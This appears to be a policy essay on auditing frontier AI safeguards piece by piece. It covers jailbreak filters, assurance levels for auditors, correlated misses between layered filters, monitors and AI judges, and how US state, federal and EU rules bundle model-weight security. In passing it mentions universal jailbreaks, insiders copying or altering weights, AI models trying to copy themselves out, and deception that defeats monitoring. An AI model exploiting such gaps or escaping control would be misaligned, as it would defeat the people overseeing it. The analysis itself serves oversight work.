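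Anthropic gives more detail on repair than on most other parts. It can often adjust its filters within one to ten days. In an experiment, it trained a filter on the first half of a set of about 16,000 test prompts, and the attackers' success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. The new filter also blocked more harmless biology questions. This is good evidence that Anthropic can repair weaknesses quickly, but it is not a dated record of its actual repairs.

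In the same report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. This estimate is more useful to an official than the 99.7%, and it is the closest the report comes to setting the limits that its monitoring criterion requires. The report lists many things Anthropic will monitor and several findings that might lead the company to strengthen its safeguards, such as "excessive public exploits", but does not specify how many exploits would be excessive.

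How fast a repair must be depends on how long the harm takes. Using example inputs, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. The risk took three months to cross their threshold, so a one-month limit on repairs was short enough. For a threat that takes a few days, a month would be far too long, a problem they leave open.

Assessors hardly need statistics to check two-person authorisation, because a computer can compare every logged access with the list of approvals. But this check misses any access that isn't logged. If people can open a backup copy without the approval system, properly approved requests are not evidence about that copy, however many there are. The assessor's most important document is therefore a complete list of the copies and exceptions.

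To check a claim that a limit on outgoing data prevents anyone from copying a model's full weights, an assessor needs evidence of the size of the weights, the limit, and how quickly staff would notice a transfer. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and no more than 20 gigabytes a day can leave the servers, a full copy takes at least 50 days. The claim is true if staff would reliably notice the transfer sooner than that.

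### How much access does the assessor need?

An auditor can check a live filter with little more than an account and the developer's permission, but needs access to almost everything the company runs to check the list of copies. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which combines the auditor's access with the confidence that the audit can support.

| Level | Time | Access | What an audit can support | What it can miss |
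|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1**, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and some internal information | No sign of a given danger under standard tests | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2**, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal outputs, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews | The company followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud |
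| **AAL-3**, high | Several years | Full access to models, detailed logs, and the right to examine anything | No major undisclosed training runs, and little room for corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| **AAL-4**, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Compliance even if the company is trying to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion, compromised hardware supply chains |

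They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

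Outside testing in 2025 mostly looked like AAL-1. The Future of Life Institute reported that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before a release was two to three weeks at OpenAI and three to five weeks at Google DeepMind. xAI reported more than five weeks but did not name its evaluators. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 were closer to AAL-2 in length, but METR spent them studying the speed of research rather than auditing the safeguards in the tables.

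Of the eight parts, only the filters can be tested at AAL-1, where the tester can compare a model's answers with the filters on and off. To check monitoring, vetting and repair, an auditor needs the logs, incident records and interviews available at AAL-2. An auditor at AAL-2 could also check a sample of weight accesses, but ruling out a forgotten copy or an unlisted exception would require the right to look anywhere, which comes with AAL-3. Checking insider detection requires at least AAL-3, and AAL-4 if the people who run the monitoring might be deceiving the auditor.

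A label such as "AAL-2", like a pass, can therefore hide differences between parts. An audit at that level might support strong conclusions about vetting but weak ones about insiders. Giving each part its own level would prevent readers from assuming equal confidence in all of them.

### What the public can see, and what nobody can settle yet

Without helping attackers, a developer could publish the topics and models its filters cover, the number of trials and failures, repair times, the number of exempt users, and whether it has two-person authorisation and an insider threat programme. Outsiders can confirm a little of this. Permitted testers can try the live filters, and people who report jailbreaks know when they reported them and whether the repair held. The rest is self-declared until an assessor checks it.

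Developers often publish less than this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. In that result, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader cannot work out how often a user would have received a harmful response.

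Other evidence has to stay with an assessor, including alert thresholds, lists of exceptions, customer files and rules for detecting dishonest employees. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes sending most indicators about insider threats confidentially to regulators and leaving them out of the public summary. Anthropic similarly keeps the details of its threat models and of its safeguards on partners' platforms internal. Assessors can still check confidential evidence. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British security think tank RUSI, recommends giving them only the access and data they need, for a limited time.

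Some claims cannot be verified by any current method, even with full access. Testing can show only that capable people looked for a universal jailbreak for a stated time and did not find one, not that none exists. Testing also cannot establish that a failure is very rare. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent trials, and although AI systems can write millions of test requests, most would be too similar to count as independent.

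Exercises also cannot show that security staff would catch a skilled insider who knows how the monitoring works and has a legitimate reason to use the weights. Since AAL-4 does not yet exist, no auditor can rule out determined deception by the company itself. A developer can still make narrower claims that an assessor can check, such as "security staff noticed all four unannounced exercises this year", and mark the broader claim "not shown".

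## If every part passes, is the whole safe?

Suppose a developer passes every part of the two requirements on misuse and model weights, and the assessor has good evidence for each part. A reader would learn far more from those results than from a single "pass", but could still overestimate how safe the model is, because safeguards can fail together and the connections between them can fail even when each one works. Critics also object that lists of parts encourage box-ticking, cost too much to check, and show attackers which weaknesses to target.

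### When two safeguards miss the same attack

If a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and a monitor behind it also misses 5%, only 0.25% of them get past both, provided the safeguards miss independently. In dependent failure, safeguards fail together more often than their separate rates imply. This matters for AI because Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out.

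Let e₁ and e₂ be the two miss rates and r the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the safeguards miss exactly the same cases. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives the probability that both miss as

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate predicted under independence. The second is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two misses, where a yes-or-no event with probability e has standard deviation √(e(1 − e)). When both miss rates are 5%, the product of these standard deviations is 0.0475. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds 1.43 percentage points to the 0.25%, for a total of about 1.7%, nearly seven times the independent figure. The monitor then misses a third of the requests that get past the filter, although it misses only one in twenty overall. If only the two separate rates are known, the joint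 rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%.

The classic test of the independence assumption comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities work from one specification, each writing a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

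Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, their separate failure rates would put this number at about 126. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

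Having several versions still helped. An average version failed about 700 times in the million tests, while a majority vote among three would have failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. Defenders of the technique argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the shared faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a method close to the critics' own, had reached the same conclusion. It also stressed that Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their programs, and that predictions assuming it may therefore be too optimistic.

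AI models that write programs have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs' errors had been independent.

### Measurements on AI safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents fail together. These agents use tools and could, for example, delete a company's database. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check used 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges.

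| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The figures for the two judges imply a correlation of about 0.43. Yang estimates that two judges protect about as well as 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules with one judge about as well as 1.8 to 2.1. So adding a slightly less accurate check of a different kind can be better than adding a second judge. This advantage may not hold everywhere. On a third-party test set where every check missed most cases, the pairs of rules and a judge fell only about midway between independence and complete overlap. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

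These results also show that the seriousness of partial compliance depends on which check is missing. If a developer is required to have two judges but has only one, the share of dangerous actions that get through doubles, from 5.2% to 10.5%. If it is required to have the rules and a judge but has only the judge, the share rises eightfold, from 1.3% to 10.5%. If a certificate reported only "one of two checks missing", readers couldn't tell which case applied.

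Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attackers that adapt. They put seven safeguards around two older open models and ran an automated attacker against each safeguard separately, to see whether the same harmful tasks got past different ones. The same tasks often did, but much of the overlap seems to come from some tasks being easier than others. Two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Task difficulty accounted for 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the classifier. Yang's estimates of this share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

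The cause hardly matters to a customer, since an attack that gets past both safeguards does the same harm either way, but it matters a lot to the developer because it affects how much a given fix will help. Buying the second safeguard from a different supplier should help if the two share a design flaw, but less if some attacks are hard for any safeguard to recognise.

A shared cause of failure can also limit how much extra layers help. Eslamimehr's examples include layers that share training data, an underlying model, infrastructure or a policy that defines what is dangerous. Suppose three layers have a 1% chance of all being disabled at once, and otherwise each misses 5% of the time independently. The chance that all three miss is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³, or 1.01%, compared with 0.0125% without the shared cause. A fourth layer would hardly help, because the total can't fall below 1%.

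Assessors therefore have good reason not to multiply the results for separate parts. Returning to a single verdict would not help, because it contains even less information about joint failures. To measure dependence between the safeguards, an assessor has to run the same cases through both and record each result. The tests suggested earlier would not be enough, because they use different cases for each safeguard: 299 requests for the filter and 29 planted conversations for the monitor. About 1,200 independent shared cases with no joint miss would support a claim that the joint miss rate is below 0.25%.

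Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. A developer that claims such a rate for its combined safeguards is therefore assuming independence, and the certificate should state that assumption.

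### Working parts, broken joins

A system can also fail even when each of its safeguards works. A monitor might flag a dangerous conversation within an hour but send the alert to an inbox nobody reads. The monitor would pass its test, and so would a repair team that quickly fixes every weakness reported to it, even though the team would not learn of this one.

In Yang's test, one judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of allowing or blocking them. A referral stops an action only if a human is there to review it and decides correctly, and Yang had no data on that. Counting the referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. An assessor would also have to decide how to count referrals, and a pass for the judge could depend on a reviewer whom nobody had checked.

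Alotaibi and Ahmed compared predictions based on individual safeguards with tests of the assembled system. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through than they had predicted. In one test, the system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Part of the difficulty is that when one safeguard in a sequence alters a request, it changes what the next one receives. Establishing when guarantees on components extend to the complete system is still a research challenge, according to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026).

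An assessor should test the whole system as well as its parts. Some connections between parts can be checked as requirements of their own, such as "a member of staff reads every serious alert within a day". The assessor should also send realistic attacks through the complete system and report that result separately.

A test of the whole can't replace tests of the parts, though, because a strong safeguard can hide a broken one. Suppose the filter misses only one dangerous request in 1,000 and the monitor behind it has stopped working. If an assessor sends 300 independent dangerous requests through the system, the filter has a 74% chance of stopping them all. The system would then pass the test, and nobody would learn that the monitor was broken until attackers got past the filter.

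### Can one certifier cover everything?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that AI agents need separate certification at three stages. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms, bring water if a resident needs it, and leave people alone during rest periods. The system can check the robot's plan against its instructions before the robot moves, but it needs sensor reports to check whether a room is open to the robot, and it can check whether the arm is pushing too hard only while the arm is moving. A single certifier could cover all three stages, but they object that it would still have to work in stages, with "internal boundaries hidden from external inspection", so an auditor could not tell how reliable each stage was.

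This is close to the case against compound requirements, and it is right that an assessor who sees only the final decision cannot tell why the robot avoided a closed room. The robot may have detected that the room was closed, or it may have happened to take another route.

But this is a position paper, and its claim that three layers are "structurally required" is weaker than it looks. If someone built a single component that did all three checks well, Bensalem and colleagues would still count it as a three-layer design, so no working system could refute the claim. The conclusion also depends on their requirements for a good certificate, such as the requirement that a plan be approved before any observation of the world. Their third layer mainly concerns physical movement and fits a robot better than a chatbot.

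The argument isn't evidence that certifying each layer makes agents safer, either. In the paper's illustration, the layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. These figures guarantee only that all three work at once at least 77% of the time (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2). If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, that figure could be about 86%. Bensalem and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and acknowledge that nobody can yet properly estimate the necessary probabilities for AI agents.

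Their design also differs from a filter with a monitor behind it. The robot needs all its layers to work, whereas a monitor is a backup for the filter, so correlation between failures affects the two designs in opposite ways. Suppose two layers each fail 5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises the chance that both work from 90.25% to about 91.7%, which helps slightly if the system needs both. But it also makes them nearly seven times as likely to fail together, which matters if one is the other's backup. A certificate should therefore state whether its parts are backups for one another or are each necessary.

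### Do lists make security worse?

Another objection is that a list of parts rewards a developer for completing the list. Yang's results show how this could happen with AI safeguards. Adding a pack of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20%, but the pack caught nothing that had slipped past any panel of three judges. A crude blocklist missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught two or three that each panel had missed. If an assessor scored each safeguard separately, the developer would get credit for the rule pack and might drop the blocklist.

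Lists can also go out of date and discourage better designs. For example, a requirement for two-person approval might deter a developer from building hardware that never releases the weights in usable form. These risks are the main argument for outcome standards like the one Anthropic adopted in 2024.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, offers the best comparison. It covers US security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and includes interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. One security manager found the detailed rules for handling classified information easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Other interviewees thought detailed rules too rigid, and one expert warned that companies may treat them as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are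 secure once they finish it.

The federal programme for the chemical industry set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each site decide how to meet them. This flexibility is useful because sites differ. A fence would make little sense for a university laboratory in the middle of an open campus, where locks and access checks on the building would work better. But guidance on meeting the outcomes can go out of date. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some sites found it no longer relevant. An outcome such as "secure the computer systems" may last for decades, but companies still need advice on what it means, and that advice needs updating just as a list of required measures would.

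Outcome standards also demand more judgement. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies may use their freedom to underinvest, and that auditors will disagree about how much security is enough. Smaller health care providers struggled with the risk assessments that US health-privacy rules require. When the government began auditing a sample of organisations under those rules instead of relying mainly on self-assessment, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. That last finding is stronger evidence against self-assessment than against outcome standards, since defence contractors who assessed themselves against a detailed list also did badly.

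Mitch and colleagues could not conclude which approach gives the best security, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are. They propose a mix of specific rules, required outcomes and requirements that depend on the risk for developers of high-risk AI models. They suggest that the rules might prescribe basic measures such as access controls in detail, but give companies more freedom in how they deal with insider threats.

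An assessor can split a requirement without prescribing a method, which keeps many of the benefits of outcome standards. For example, the assessor could divide the outcome "the weights are highly protected against theft" into protection against outside hackers, employees and suppliers, and give a verdict on each. A developer could still pass with a better design, as long as it named the safeguard and showed that it worked.

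Part of the objection also holds. A company can satisfy three narrower outcomes and still be open to a fourth kind of attack, which a broad outcome would cover even if nobody had thought to list it. It is therefore sensible to keep the broad outcome as well and give it its own verdict, which may have to be "not shown" even when every listed part passes. This will disappoint companies that want a certificate showing only passes, but it is more accurate.

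### The cost of checking

Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the security rules for defence work a serious barrier. Large companies can spread the cost over more contracts, so a demanding scheme may protect them from competition. This is a good reason to limit detailed checks to developers whose models could do great harm. There are few of them, and most can afford an audit costing a million dollars or more.

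A shortage of assessors may be harder to solve. The US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies became so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved. If checking each AI safeguard separately caused similar delays, customers might use uncertified AI systems, and the more thorough scheme would leave them less protected.

Some of the additional work takes little effort, however. An assessor who is already sending test requests through a filter can send them through the monitor too and record both results. Eight parts make 28 possible pairs, but most of them need no joint test. Assessors need to test only the pairs in which one safeguard is supposed to catch what the other misses, which excludes, for example, vetting of trusted users paired with limits on copying the weights.

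### Who should see the gaps?

A public list of missing parts could help attackers, so one remedy is to publish only the verdict and give the details to a limited group, such as a regulator, independent evaluators and a few major customers.

Secrecy protects some safeguards better than others. It can keep an outside hacker from learning about a weak server, but it helps less when insider threat detection is missing, because employees may already know that nobody is monitoring them.

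A leak also becomes more likely as the group grows. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking the details in a year, ten members have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and 100 members have about a 63% chance. The 1% figure is invented, but a scheme that shared every gap with every customer would soon come close to publishing them.

Publication also puts pressure on companies in a way that a confidential report does not. The US nuclear regulator posts its enforcement actions online, and the health department has a page, often called the "wall of shame", that lists medical record breaches affecting more than 500 people. Mitch and colleagues think this pressure works best where trust matters and customers can leave. If only a limited group knows about a gap, someone in it needs the power to act. A nuclear regulator can suspend a plant's licence, but an evaluator who depends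 on a developer for access can do little except complain.

Giving the details to a limited group is therefore reasonable, but publishing only a "pass" would still mislead the public. The public verdict should at least state how many parts are missing and when the developer must fix them. For example, "Seven of eight parts are in place. The regulator has the details of the eighth, which the developer must fix by 1 March." An attacker would learn that a weakness exists but not where to find it. If even that is too dangerous, the assessor could withhold the verdict until the developer has fixed the problem. The developer would have a good reason to fix it quickly, because it would have no certificate to show its customers in the meantime.

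## Do the AI rules of 2025 and 2026 bundle safeguards, and how could they be reworded?

An assessor can report that seven of eight parts of a requirement are in place only if someone has divided it into eight parts. The 2025 and 2026 rules for frontier developers mostly describe safeguards in broad terms and let the company judge first whether it has them. The rules differ more in who sees the evidence.

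### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page text. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers:

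- The company has internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

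The accord separates these four jobs clearly, but each layer still has several parts. The first requires controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model, as quoted by Duball. Monitoring both capabilities and alignment, during both training and deployment, makes four parts, and the three kinds of risk the accord names (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats) divide these further. A company could monitor its deployed models for hacking skills and never examine their alignment during training. The external auditor would then have to decide whether "the controls" work, and none of the four layers includes a rule for combining a good finding with a bad one. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the layers requires publishing the findings.

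Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and an assessor might have helped to design the controls under review. The criticism is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules.

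The accord had no deadlines. Stan lists the five commitments with deadlines that the White House published in early December. The last column below shows the least a company could do to meet each one.

| Deadline | Commitment | The least that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Appoint the team, which starts monitoring later |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract, with no audit begun |
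| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Announce controls that are years away |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Adopt undemanding standards that the company wrote itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | Try to arrange a meeting that doesn't take place |

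"Hire an external auditor" has one actor, one action and one object, so it would satisfy the engineers' rule against compound requirements, but it covers only the first step of an audit. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. On 1 January a company could truthfully announce that it had met the commitment on external auditing, and many readers would assume that someone had checked its safeguards.

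The order of the deadlines adds to the problem. The auditors are due a month before the internal standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no agreed standard to audit against. The board committee could hold its first review on the day the standards take effect, when there would be no operating evidence for any new control.

A better commitment would need only a few more words, such as "By 31 December, hire an external auditor who did not design the controls. By 30 June, publish which controls the auditor tested and how many worked." Companies do have to hire auditors before the auditors can finish anything, and short deadlines at least get the work started. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". Some signatories already have outside assessors working inside the company.

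Outsiders cannot analyse every federal text in this way. The White House has worked on a framework for vetting frontier models before release, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the details, which only a select group of companies would know. If a company announces that its model passed, the public will not know what the requirements were.

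### California: four parts in nine words

SB 53, the California law at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, places its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

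That phrase contains four parts, because it covers two acts and two groups of people who might commit them. The parts need different safeguards. A limit on how fast data can leave the servers makes it harder to copy the weights but does nothing to stop someone from altering them, for example to plant a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour. A firewall helps against outsiders but much less against an engineer who already has access. A company could therefore write a long and accurate account of its defences against outside thieves and barely mention the other three parts.

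The law requires the company to describe its approach to the four and then follow that description, but not to achieve any of them. This gives developers a reason to be vague. If a company writes that "a second person approves every access to the weights", it breaks its framework the first time someone gets in alone. It could hardly break a framework that says only "we maintain robust access controls". Publishing the frameworks discourages vagueness to some extent, since critics can point out that a framework is empty, but they cannot sue over it.

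The company first judges for itself whether it has complied. Only California's attorney general can sue it, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an outside audit or a separate finding on each safeguard. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

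One provision applies directly to hidden partial compliance. It bars a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its framework. A developer that claimed full compliance while knowing that a safeguard was missing could be in breach, even if every word of the claim was defensible. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that sincerely misread a compound requirement would probably not be in breach.

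### How detailed should a framework be?

How much the law achieves will depend largely on how detailed these frameworks are. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the level of detail among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Others include which companies the rules should cover and how to sort incident reports.

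Ziosi and colleagues recommend the approach their title describes. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, because the companies have much of the expertise, and government bodies then verify their claims. The report bases the case for trust on what it calls an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. This is a good reason not to write a long list of compulsory safeguards into law yet.

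But the other half of the approach requires some detail, because a government body cannot verify a claim as vague as "robust access controls". At a minimum, a framework should name each safeguard, the systems it covers and a result that would show the safeguard had failed. The company would still choose the safeguards, so the state would not have to decide which ones are best.

Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that some questions about implementation will remain open. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, which matters because more detailed frameworks achieve little if nobody checks them. Frontier developers have an interest in how much they must disclose, and Ziosi and colleagues note that one of their report's writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI, both after finishing their work on it.

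### New York, Illinois and a possible federal law

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 imposed a much broader duty, requiring developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". This phrase names no safeguard, so an assessor would have had to decide which safeguards were appropriate before listing the requirement's parts. A court might have had to make that decision after an accident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and made publishing a framework the main duty. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The main duties take effect in January 2027.

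Ziosi and colleagues count Illinois and New York among the states whose frameworks SB 53 has inspired. Any state that copies California's list of subjects also copies its bundling, including the four-part phrase on model weights.

The same wording could become federal law. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would be based on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 and would override the states' own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A single law would spare companies from complying with several slightly different ones, but it would also remove the chance to see whether one state's more detailed wording works better than another's.

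### The EU code: more detail, mostly for the regulator

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but it offers companies one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties on these models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the code's safety and security chapter, companies promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and the physical infrastructure that runs them. This promise has at least two parts, since a company could protect its software well but leave its data centre physically unguarded. "Adequate" also leaves room for judgement. Unlike SB 53, the chapter splits the promise into separate requirements. A company must state which attackers its security should withstand, including insiders. An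 appendix groups specific measures under five headings. One heading covers insider threats, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It chooses the substitute itself, whereas a US defence contractor needs a ruling from the department's chief information officer. The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little, but it means a developer's older models gradually drop out of the commitment as downloadable models improve.

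The company decides whether its own safeguards are adequate and explains the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must describe the safeguards in place and how they meet its security goal. At least once a year, it must also assess whether it followed its own framework and record any failures to do so. The regulator therefore receives something close to a profile, with a place for exceptions. The public gets much less, because companies promise to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive details.

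None of these texts combines all the useful elements. The accord provides for an outside auditor but not published findings, while SB 53 requires publication but no audit. Under the EU code, the regulator gets details about individual safeguards, but a customer choosing between two models may see few of them.

### Who would write a common standard?

Companies that write their own standards will split them into separate requirements in different ways, or not at all, which makes comparison difficult. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, Mascellino reports. These meetings could lead to an industry standards body, although the companies have not committed to creating one.

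Such a body can write detailed requirements. The payment card industry's council produced both the standard for card data and the reporting template that lets assessors mark a requirement "Not Tested". But the card companies that founded the council were writing rules mainly for other businesses, such as shops, whose carelessness could cost the card companies money. The AI signatories know more about frontier models than anyone else, but they would be writing rules for themselves, which gives them a reason to set the minimum at a level they all already meet.

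OpenAI's proposal would instead give a larger role to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Institute for Security and Technology. CAISI is part of NIST, so it could draw on colleagues who have already split security requirements into determination statements. However, a public standard does not guarantee outside checks. In the defence programme, NIST's statements are still in place, but the wider use of outside checks against them is on hold.

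The audit profession is a third candidate. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and independent reviews of their work. Desai also welcomes a joint offering from AIUC, which has its own certification for AI agents, and the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2. It combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of the agents. Quarterly tests would reduce the problem of lapsed safeguards, but readers would not learn which safeguards a company lacks unless the report lists them.

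Companies could propose the parts, a public body could decide which ones a verdict must cover, and independent assessors could make the findings. That would draw on the companies' expertise without letting them decide alone what counts as a pass.

### A rewritten clause

SB 53's phrase on model weights is a good candidate for rewriting because its four parts are easy to identify. The version below still lets the company choose its safeguards but, unlike the current law, requires findings as well as a description.

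> A large frontier developer shall describe how it protects unreleased model weights against the attackers named in its framework. It shall report a separate finding on whether it prevents each of the following:
>
> (a) copying of the weights by outsiders;
>
> (b) alteration of the weights by outsiders;
>
> (c) unauthorised copying by insiders, including employees, contractors and AI systems with permission to use the weights;
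>
> (d) unauthorised alteration by the same insiders.
>
> **Findings.** Each finding is "shown" or "not shown". A written policy alone cannot support "shown".
>
> **Overall verdict.** The developer may claim to meet this section only if all four findings are "shown". It shall state the number of open exceptions in the same sentence as that claim.
>
> **Exceptions.** The developer shall keep a register of every system that a finding does not cover, with the part affected, the reason, any substitute measure and a closing date. No exception may cover a system that holds a complete copy of the weights.
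>
> **Publication.** The developer shall publish each finding, its date, who made it, whether that person relied on documents, interviews or tests, and the number of open exceptions.

Part (c) includes people who already have access because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard left them out. The last sentence on exceptions prevents a company from passing every part by moving its most exposed server into the register. The rule on written policies fills a gap in the NIST guide.

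An imaginary developer might publish this profile:

| Part | Finding | Made by | Evidence | Open exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Copying by outsiders | Shown | Outside assessor, March 2027 | Tests | 0 |
| (b) Alteration by outsiders | Shown | Outside assessor, March 2027 | Tests | 1 |
| (c) Copying by insiders | Not shown | Company, January 2027 | Documents, interviews | 0 |
| (d) Alteration by insiders | Shown | Outside assessor, March 2027 | Tests | 0 |

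Under the present law, the same company could publish a paragraph about its "comprehensive protections against internal and external threats". The rewritten clause would stop it from claiming to meet the section, but it could write, "We have shown three of the four parts. We have not yet shown protection against copying by insiders." A customer could then ask when the company expects to show the fourth.

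### What the rewrite would cost

The developer would have to keep the register, arrange the tests and publish any unflattering results. The safeguards should cost nothing extra if the company already has what its framework describes. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit that includes logs and interviews would cost at least $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover. A thorough check of the insider parts would need deeper access and could cost several million dollars a year, or about 1% of that revenue or less. The rewritten clause would still let a company make the findings itself, but readers would be able to see that it had.

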